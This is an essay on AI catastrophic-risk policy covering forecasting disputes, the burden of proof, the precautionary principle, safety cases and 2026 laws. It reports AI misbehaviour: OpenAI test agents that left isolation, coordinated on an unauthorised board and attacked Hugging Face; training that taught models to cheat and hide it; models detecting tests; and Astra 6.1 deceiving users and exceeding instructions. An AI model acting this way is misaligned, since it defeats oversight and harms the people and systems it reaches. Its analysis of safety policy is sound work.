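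Narayanan and Kapoor devised a thought experiment to show why we can't use track records to decide whose forecasts of rare events to trust. Imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of everything they are asked about, and suppose these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he never gives a figure below 1%, so he would say 1% for something with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, but G's error hardly affects his score. If G's floor is *ε*, their average scores differ by about *ε*<sup>2</sup> under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts. Luck changes an average of *N* scores by about √(0.1/*N*), so *N* has to be of the order of 1/*ε*<sup>4</sup> for the effect of luck to be much smaller than the difference. With a floor of 1%, this means comparing about a hundred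 million forecasts. Under another common rule, the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

Someone could exaggerate small risks all her life without anyone finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many forecasters do. They say that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They also point out that the logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so it is safer to estimate high.

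They admit that forecasters may also have reasons to aim low, but decline to examine those reasons. They argue that the "burden of evidence is thus asymmetric" because campaigners use high estimates to justify restrictions, so anyone who offers a high number must defend it against the suspicion of bias. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to impose a restriction, but it is a poor way to estimate the risk, because someone who corrects only for upward errors will underestimate it.

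The penalty for guessing too low is also a weaker deterrent than it seems, because if an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. A sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million therefore faces no more risk of embarrassment than G does.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves find numbers hard to avoid. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would be comfortable calling optimistic. This implies that an optimist's figure would be about 0.015%, which is itself an estimate and is just below the threshold for the research programme in the earlier example.

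Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. One reader asked how they could be confident that restrictions would make the risk worse if nobody can forecast it. They gave their reasons in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies and create single points of failure, and that society would do better to strengthen its defences against whatever goes wrong. This is plausible, but it is also a forecast, with no better reference class than the forecasts they criticised.

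Another reader raised a problem that affects everyone's estimates. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if people do nothing, then ask how much a defence would reduce it. With AI, "if people do nothing" has no clear meaning. AI wouldn't exist without human effort, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway because customers want them to be. When Hubinger says 10%, it is unclear how much safety work he assumes, so a minister can't tell how much a new law would help.

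Breakthrough Journal, which specialises in technology and the environment, published an essay in November 2026 by two writers who share the distaste for p(doom). They admit they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent years examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They advise readers to look closely at how the disaster is supposed to happen. Their example is the 2025 RAND study that Michael Vermeer worked on. According to the study, nuclear war could not cause extinction because there are not enough warheads, but an AI could plausibly produce powerful greenhouse gases in secret on a huge scale. The writers ask why an AI able to do that couldn't make more warheads.

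The question is fair, although an answer might make extinction look either more or less likely. The essay also says that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, since a nuclear war that left survivors would be unthinkable too. If so, people who warn about AI need to prove less than they usually try to. A government that feared a disaster on the scale of a world war would not need to know whether anyone would survive it.

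### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument that would apply even if the danger were real. They say that in a liberal democracy, a government must be able to justify its use of power to the public, and must not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The political philosopher John Rawls defended a similar principle. On such a view, a government may not close shops on Sundays merely because God commands it, even if God does command it, since citizens of other faiths could not be expected to accept that reason.

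Their example is a law against releasing AI models openly for anyone to download and adapt. Students, small companies and researchers would lose something they value, while big companies that keep their models private would lose nothing. An official who could only tell those who lost out that some forecasters had put the risk at 3% would be giving them a weak justification. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly asks how much individual liberty to give up to reduce AI risk, and recommends dismissing low-confidence long-range forecasts.

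This is the best reason for putting the burden on the people who want restrictions, because it doesn't assume that they are wrong. But if reasonable disagreement were always enough to block a law, governments could not have closed schools in March 2020 or made banks hold more capital after 2008, since respectable economists and epidemiologists disagreed about both. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that those policies had better evidence behind them. How good the evidence has to be is then the question, and it is reasonable to expect less when a rule takes away less freedom. An official needs much better evidence to stop a student from downloading a model than to make a company report when its AI agents break into someone else's computers.

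The argument also covers only the people a law would restrict. People who might die in an accident could ask for a justification too, from both the company and the government that allowed it.

### Waiting for evidence

Politicians say that policy should follow the evidence, and seldom discuss priors or falsifiability. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024, he said that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

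*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collected these statements and others like them. Martin Casado, of Andreessen's firm, wanted no new rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what anyone could already do with existing computers. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers took a milder position, writing that if a policy is "highly committal", the evidence for the risk should meet a high standard.

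Casper and colleagues think that this approach can be self-defeating, because the evidence will not emerge on its own. Companies own much of it and disclose what suits them. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, so obvious prejudice in a language model is easy to find and remove while subtler bias tends to remain. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

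They also compare today's demands for evidence with those of industries that wanted to avoid regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic measures. They argue that readers would find it hard to tell these quotations from what politicians now say about AI.

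The resemblance proves less than they suggest. By 1965, researchers had spent fifteen years publishing studies that linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had accepted the link in an official report. The doctor was wrong to ignore that evidence, but there was nothing wrong with asking for evidence. No comparable evidence exists for superintelligence. Casper and colleagues also report that five of Bommasani's sixteen co-authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Readers should have been told about those ties, but they don't weaken the proposal itself.

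Their main argument is much better. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule that the packet must list the ingredients concerns process. They concede that a lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing understanding.

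They list fifteen measures of this kind. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, describe how they would shut a system down, and report serious incidents. The law would protect employees who reported violations. In February 2025 they found nine of the fifteen fully in place in the European Union, but only one, a government institute to study AI, in the United States.

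They also explain why companies will not volunteer all this. Lawyers commonly advise firms against putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's worried email may later help someone sue. If companies must document their risks, they can no longer protect themselves this way.

Critics object that the paperwork costs money, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to take some of the most burdensome measures on the list. Critics also fear that reporting rules will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers, and that it would be strange to protect a democracy from information.

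A more serious problem is that reports on existing systems may be a poor guide to future ones. If S.K. is right that the best models can often tell when they are being tested, many favourable assessments might even make everyone too confident. Process rules would still help with questions researchers can answer now, such as how often models cheat and whether fixes last.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani's group also called for registration, incident reports and monitoring, but did not specify what regulators should do about them. Casper and colleagues leave the heavier burden of proof on anyone who wants a ban. Newsom vetoed the earlier bill, but in September 2025 he signed a narrower one that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents.

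### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the most dramatic evidence so far, but people disagree about what it shows. OpenAI had been testing agents' ability to break into computer systems. METR's investigators reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

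The Breakthrough essay explains this without assuming the agents had a will of their own. It says training rewarded cheating that went unnoticed, so the models learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a badly secured test environment, and deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products. The agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades. The essay compares such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something breaks, and says there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products sold with reasonable safeguards.

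This is a persuasive correction to talk of machines waking up, but it is weaker as reassurance. The usual argument for AI risk requires only a system that pursues something its makers did not intend, whether or not it has a will of its own, and the essay describes how OpenAI produced such a system by accident. The essay calls the idea of misalignment incoherent because people apply the word both to a model that helps build a bioweapon when told to and to one that disobeys instructions. This shows that people use the word loosely, but OpenAI's agents still attacked Hugging Face when the company did not want them to.

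The attack is strong evidence that developers cannot reliably control what their systems learn to pursue, since such an attack would be surprising if they could. It is much weaker evidence that AI will one day kill everyone. With such careless training and containment, an incident like this was quite likely even if AI never becomes a threat to humanity. The agents were trying to do well in a test, and METR's account doesn't suggest that they also aimed to survive it or gain power afterwards.

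Both sides in the dispute over falsifiability can also claim to have expected it. Yudkowsky had long said that capable systems would break out. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by cheating, as one of the most plausible risks because existing models already did it. The theories differ more about what should happen next. If iteration works, OpenAI's repairs should make later models cheat less, even in untested situations. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, later models will do better in the tests but still cheat where nobody is checking.

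The order of events supports Casper and colleagues. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI did not find out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. A duty to report incidents would not have been enough, because for a week the company did not know it had an incident to report. It would also have needed to monitor its agents properly.

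### Whether evidence moves forecasters

The dispute does not seem to be only about evidence, because people who studied the same evidence together still disagreed. After its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, for a study published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants were specialists in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Neither group moved far towards the other. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

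A sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%. The participants looked for events that might happen by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best they found was METR, or a similar group, concluding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. The July attack was alarming, but it was not a finding of that kind.

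Narayanan and Kapoor cite the study's conclusion that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview well beyond AI. Broadly, the sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and wanted strong evidence for an exception. The worried group thought that building something more capable than humans would already be exceptional enough. Sagan's saying does not settle which starting point is right. The study included only 22 people, too few to show how common each view is.

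The study's participants did not expect the next few years to settle the matter, which is awkward for anyone who wants to wait until the evidence does. The study is also awkward for those who think sceptics simply haven't listened, since these sceptics were paid to listen and did so at length. The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a severe fall in population or widespread misery in that time, and the worried group gave 40%.

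## The case that those who build must show safety

Newsom and Lofgren wanted evidence of danger before California restricted AI companies, but many people who fear a catastrophe want the companies to show that their work is safe before they go any further. They appeal to a principle that most people accept in other fields, that whoever exposes others to a serious risk should have to show that the risk is acceptable. For example, a drug company has to show that a new heart medicine is acceptably safe before selling it, rather than leaving patients to prove that it is harmful.

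### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dangers that are serious but scientifically uncertain. Governments adopted its best-known version in the Rio Declaration, at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This version is weak because someone still has to compare the measures' costs with their benefits. A governor who followed it could have vetoed California's 2024 bill on the grounds that its costs outweighed its benefits, but not merely because the science was unsettled.

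In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger statement. It calls for precautionary measures even when nobody has fully established cause and effect, and says that the proponent of an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. It doesn't mention cost-effectiveness or specify how strong the proof has to be.

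Laws on chemicals show how much it matters who bears the burden of proof. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling about 62,000 chemicals already on the market, even when little was known about their safety, unless the Environmental Protection Agency could show that one posed an unreasonable risk. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, and in 1991 a court threw most of it out because the agency had not justified it well enough. The European Union's 2006 regulation requires manufacturers to register a chemical and supply safety data before selling it, under the rule "no data, no market".

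In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges governments to regulate AI against the risk of extinction. They grant that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Their claim is ambitious, since the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined in 1998 to decide whether the principle had become binding custom. The duty would fall on governments, which might meet it by funding research and requiring tests, without making any company prove that its systems are safe.

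### Yampolskiy, Bengio and the Statement on Superintelligence

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on developers, as with any other product. He says they must show that their AI will be safe whatever it can do, whatever it learns, and however long people use it. He admits that this is a very high standard. Nobody can show that a particular pit bull is safe with everyone, and he expects it to be harder with a far more capable machine. He thinks we can hope to show, at best, "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". A system with an even chance of killing everyone would pass that test, so it can't be what he wants developers to prove. If he is right that they can't show more than that, requiring them to prove safety would amount to a ban.

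Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, makes a more moderate case. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) starts from the fact that nobody knows how to make a system smarter than people behave as its developers intend. Because the stakes are so high, he wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He thinks the reassuring arguments he has heard fall far short of that standard, and that many are only the intuitions of people who feel certain.

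He also argues that a government that waits until the danger is plain may be too late to respond, because nobody can say when such systems will arrive, and laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up. He recalls that most AI researchers, himself included, thought abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away until it was released.

Bengio sets a high standard of proof for dismissing the danger altogether, much like the one Price proposed. That standard doesn't establish which restrictions would do more good than harm, and he says that any rational decision has to weigh the pros and cons. He would accept finding a cure for cancer "a bit later" in return for more safety research. He also concedes that experts' probability estimates are not enough on their own to determine policy, so he is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on this point than one might expect.

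The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Companies may now go ahead while lawmakers remain in doubt, which the Statement's rule would prevent.

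Scientists could satisfy the first condition with evidence. The second requires the consent of the public, who could refuse superintelligence even if every expert thought it safe. This gives a voice to people who would bear the risk without having chosen it. But the Statement doesn't define "broad consensus", and a stubborn minority of scientists might keep the prohibition in force forever. Researchers would also have to gather their evidence from weaker systems. Bostrom, who thinks they can learn most from the finished system, would presumably say that the first condition is nearly impossible to meet in advance.

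### Four ways to survive

When somebody describes how AI might destroy humanity, listeners tend to object that the story is speculative. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask these listeners to explain how humanity would survive. They begin with an argument that has two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these premises fails, and they think this could happen in four main ways.

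1. Technical plateau: scientists never find out how to build AI that powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
4. Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

Anyone confident that humanity will survive advanced AI should be able to say which barrier will protect us: a plateau in AI progress, a ban, AI goals that don't conflict with ours, or human oversight. All four have problems. The money and talent going into AI make a plateau less likely, and millions of systems no smarter than people might still be dangerous enough to threaten our survival. A ban needs the whole world to agree, although each country would gain by continuing to develop AI. Powerful systems may compete with us for resources and resist our plans to control them. Oversight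 depends on fallible people and off-switches, and it has to work for thousands of years. Even a 0.1% annual risk of failure would add up to a risk of about 86% over 2,000 years.

Suppose the four barriers are independent and each has an even chance of failing. The chance that they all fail is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25%.

So someone who gives each protection an even chance of working should still accept that the danger is more than negligible. The table gives the result for other levels of confidence. The 68% row has been added to the philosophers' figures.

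| Chance that each barrier holds | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 68% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.01% |

The barriers might fail together. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and each barrier fails 20% of the time in a careful world and 80% of the time in a careless one. Each still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all four fail rises to about 21%. Cappelen and colleagues account for this by asking how likely each barrier is to fail *if the earlier ones have failed*. Their 6.25% comes from putting all four conditional chances at 50%.

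The exercise is useful because it exposes assumptions. Someone who says "we'll just switch it off" is relying on oversight and should have some idea of how it would work. But Cappelen and colleagues also claim that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk, and their own arithmetic doesn't support this. Giving each of the four barriers a 68% chance of holding brings the risk down to about 1%. So does giving a technical plateau a 92% chance and each of the other three barriers a 50% chance.

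The philosophers' estimates also cover a few thousand years. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought a catastrophe far more likely within a thousand years than before 2100, so they could accept much of this argument without worrying about the present decade. Some sceptics will also reject the starting assumption that powerful AI will destroy us unless something stops it, because they may not expect AI to try. The philosophers do give reasons for expecting conflict, and how much sceptics have to prove depends on how good those reasons are.

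### Dangers that build up slowly

In a reply, *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics welcomes the shift in the burden of proof but thinks the list of barriers is incomplete. She borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, like a deliberate nuclear war. An accumulative one happens when many connected systems weaken over years until a shock brings them down together.

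Vredenburgh gives the example of a financial crisis. Over several decades, deregulation let banks keep less and less cash in reserve. This caused no visible trouble because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, and regulators saw no failures that might have prompted them to tighten the rules. Then the reserves fell below a tipping point. AI could weaken politics, the economy and the armed forces in a similar way without becoming superintelligent. Humanity could therefore face disaster even if the first barrier held, so the 6.25% figure leaves out some routes to it.

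Slow-building danger also makes it harder to rely on accidents to bring about a ban. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is one of the most likely routes to one, and even suggest that safety researchers put more effort into exploiting accidents and less into preventing them. Vredenburgh replies that a system may grow steadily more fragile without any such early warning. She adds that a regulator who deliberately left safety rules weak, hoping an accident would rally support for a ban, would be using the victims merely as a means. She would rather test how well whole systems withstand shocks, as central banks have tested commercial banks since the 2008 crisis.

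Vredenburgh also raises a difficulty for the precautionary principle. Bengio thinks scientific decision theory leads to the principle, but she points out that people often present it as an alternative to weighing expected harms and benefits. It also leads to different conclusions depending on how many decisions an official considers at once. Suppose each new model adds 0.01% to the chance of extinction. An official who judges the models one by one will find the added risk tiny and the benefits large, and will approve them all. After a thousand approvals, the total risk is about 9.5%. If he had considered the whole series together, he would probably have rejected it. A burden of proof on developers has the same problem, because every company might honestly show that its latest model adds very little risk.

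### Physicists who checked before they built

Builders have sometimes accepted the burden of proof when somebody suggested that their work might end the world. The physicists who worried in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the air calculated whether it could before they tested one. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation in a secret Los Alamos report dated August 1946. A fire in the atmosphere could spread only if fusing nitrogen nuclei released energy faster than the hot gas lost it. They made assumptions that favoured ignition, and still found that the gas would lose more energy to radiation than fusion released at any temperature.

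The physicists ended by recommending more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. By that time the United States had exploded five atomic bombs. They had taken the danger seriously and were right about it, but they were the only people who could check their answer.

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went through a more open process before it started up in 2008. Critics feared that its collisions would make microscopic black holes that could swallow the Earth, or strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, published safety reviews in 2003 and 2008. Their main argument was that cosmic rays hit the Earth at higher energies than the collider can reach, and had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of its experimental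 programmes without destroying the planet.

The critics replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. Astronomers see many very old stars of these kinds that still exist.

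Just as a critic of AI risk should allow for mistakes in her own reasoning, so should a builder. In a 2010 paper, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg applied this to the collider, splitting the chance of disaster into two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the risk is one in a billion if an argument is sound and one in 10,000 if it is flawed. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, the total risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the argument.

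Experts do make such errors. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in it would play no part in the explosion. Experts can also get arithmetic wrong. Cappelen and colleagues write that if each barrier has between a 5% and a 25% chance of holding, the probability of doom is between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

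This means that builders can't claim to be more certain that a project is safe than that their reasoning is sound, and that two independent arguments are better than one very precise one. It doesn't show that the collider was dangerous. CERN had two arguments for its safety, one based on cosmic rays and the other on stars. AI companies have no equation for how a superintelligent system would behave, and no natural record of such systems leaving planets unharmed.

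### What a safety case contains

Other industries, including aviation and nuclear power, use safety cases where they can't calculate everything. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. British oil companies use them because of the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, when explosions and fire on a North Sea platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended requiring each operator to show a regulator how it would control the major hazards on its platform.

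The report opens with a main claim, for example that a chatbot won't help an amateur make a biological weapon, and states whom the claim covers, such as customers using the company's website. It then breaks this into smaller claims: that a filter blocks dangerous answers, that customers can't get round the filter, and that thieves can't copy the model and run it without one. Under each claim, the company gives its test results and its reasons for trusting the tests. A reviewer who doubts one test can then see how much of the argument depends on it.

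In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments AI developers can make for a system's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, or that it can be trusted not to try. For very advanced systems, the developer might also defer to other AI systems that have earned trust as advisers. Inability is the easiest of these to test, but it is also the first to stop applying as systems become more capable. Once OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it could no longer argue that the model was too weak to do serious damage.

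A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for 30 years. AI developers have far less practice at writing safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the debate about using them for the most advanced AI as "nascent" and set out to rethink its foundations.

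### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI publicly accepted part of the burden of proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

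Under OpenAI's guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep records that nobody can alter, track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop work if that rate exceeds a set limit. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each safety case, that any of them should be able to veto the training, and that their performance reviews should take safety into account.

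OpenAI had already reversed the burden of proof for individual alarms. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that monitors models while they use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. The company also held back its largest planned training run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release.

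The company still judges the safety of its own models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards and the leadership may reject its advice, although a committee of the board oversees the decision. These reviews can stop a release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it deceived users more than its predecessor did and went beyond its instructions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he didn't know whether the proposed safety cases would be enough, but that a full version would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

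On the most extreme danger, OpenAI now uses language close to the Statement on Superintelligence. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal hours after Amodei's essay of 30 November. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of ability, but left open who would enforce this.

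### What the law requires in December 2026

Hardly any of this is a legal duty. The table shows the main laws that apply to developers of general-purpose AI.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar, with faster incident reports | No |
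| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | No |
| China's measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Assess security and file with the authorities before offering a public service | In practice, yes |

The two American laws mainly require disclosure. A company that publishes a poor safety plan and follows it has largely complied with California's law. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban.

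The European law comes closer to making developers show safety, because it requires them to reduce the risks as well as describe them. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, and to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why. The code also calls for independent evaluators in many cases. This resembles a safety case, but signing is voluntary and the office doesn't have to approve the report before a model is released. European rules that require a formal assessment of high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, had not taken effect in December 2026. China checks models in advance, but mainly for forbidden political content, discrimination and similar faults, not for loss of human control.

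OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a guide to its legal compliance published in May, says that some of the company's internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. The framework covers released models and only some internal uses, so it does not cover much of what worried people about the Hugging Face attack.

In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). But an earlier OpenAI plan, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined in June, would have written the laws of California and New York and an Illinois bill into federal law, then stopped states from adding their own. Those rules mostly require disclosure, so the plan would not have shifted the burden of proof to developers. Congress had passed no law of either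 kind by the start of December.

### Whether anyone can prove an AI safe

A developer could bear the burden of proof and meet it with good evidence rather than certainty. Regulators don't ask for certainty about aircraft or medicines, and British safety law generally requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The usual objection, that nobody can prove a complicated system safe, confuses the burden of proof with the standard of proof.

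It is hard to get enough evidence to show that a very dangerous system is safe. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. (The limit is the failure rate *p* at which a model would have only a 5% chance of passing every trial, so (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.) To show with the same confidence that a disastrous failure happens less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way when it could tell that it was being tested.

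The objection is largely right for superintelligence. No company could meet a demanding safety standard today, so putting the burden of proof on developers would amount to a ban for now. The Statement's supporters openly accept this. Others who say only that developers should "prove it's safe" ought to admit it too, and defend the ban despite its drawbacks.

### Whether precaution forbids itself

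Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle is paralysing because regulation creates risks too. A government that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and one that delays a medicine may let patients die. If every activity that might do serious harm needs proof of safety, precautions need it too. For example, someone could cite Bostrom's argument about the people who die while the world waits for superintelligence and demand, under the Wingspread rule, that supporters of a pause prove that pausing is harmless.

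One reply is that the rule applies to people who do something new, and waiting isn't an activity. This works for a company that holds back its own model, but it is less convincing for a government, which acts when it forbids something.

A better reply limits the principle to certain catastrophes. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower version for the worst risks, when nobody can assign probabilities to them. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out conditions under which it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case. People must have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain by gambling, and face outcomes they can't accept. He added that the feared outcome must be realistic, so those who warn of it still have to show that it is.

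Narayanan and Kapoor's attack on p(doom) helps meet the first of Gardiner's conditions. If the probability estimates are worthless, that is a reason to use a rule that doesn't need them, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have to oppose that rule on other grounds. The condition about gains is harder to meet. A healthy 30-year-old may be content to wait for the medicine that superintelligence would bring, but someone dying of cancer could gain a great deal from the gamble.

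### Whether approval protects the largest companies

The think tank behind the Luddite Award made the economic objection in its 2019 report *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. It preferred an "innovation principle", under which most new technologies go ahead and governments deal with problems as they arise. Sacks made the same complaint in 2026 when he warned against a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

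Drug regulation gives some support to critics of requiring proof of safety. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen by more than half since Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, but patients probably lost some good ones too. Sacks' comparison to the DMV is weaker support, because people who hate its queues still want drivers to be tested.

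How much an approval rule would slow development depends on what it covers. Requiring approval for every product that contains AI would be very expensive, but a rule that covered only the few most capable models would exempt nearly all companies. OpenAI's leaders argue that common standards would help careful developers, who now fall behind rivals that take fewer precautions.

The worry about incumbents is harder to answer. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027. OpenAI also wants to base its capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that its published scores come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them. A company that helps write the test and supplies the tool for scoring it has an advantage over a newcomer.

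Independent testers could reduce that advantage, and lawmakers can exempt small firms. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects start-ups from the paperwork, but it would also exempt a start-up with a dangerous model from most of the duties.

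## How dismissal and alarm affect the credibility of risk claims

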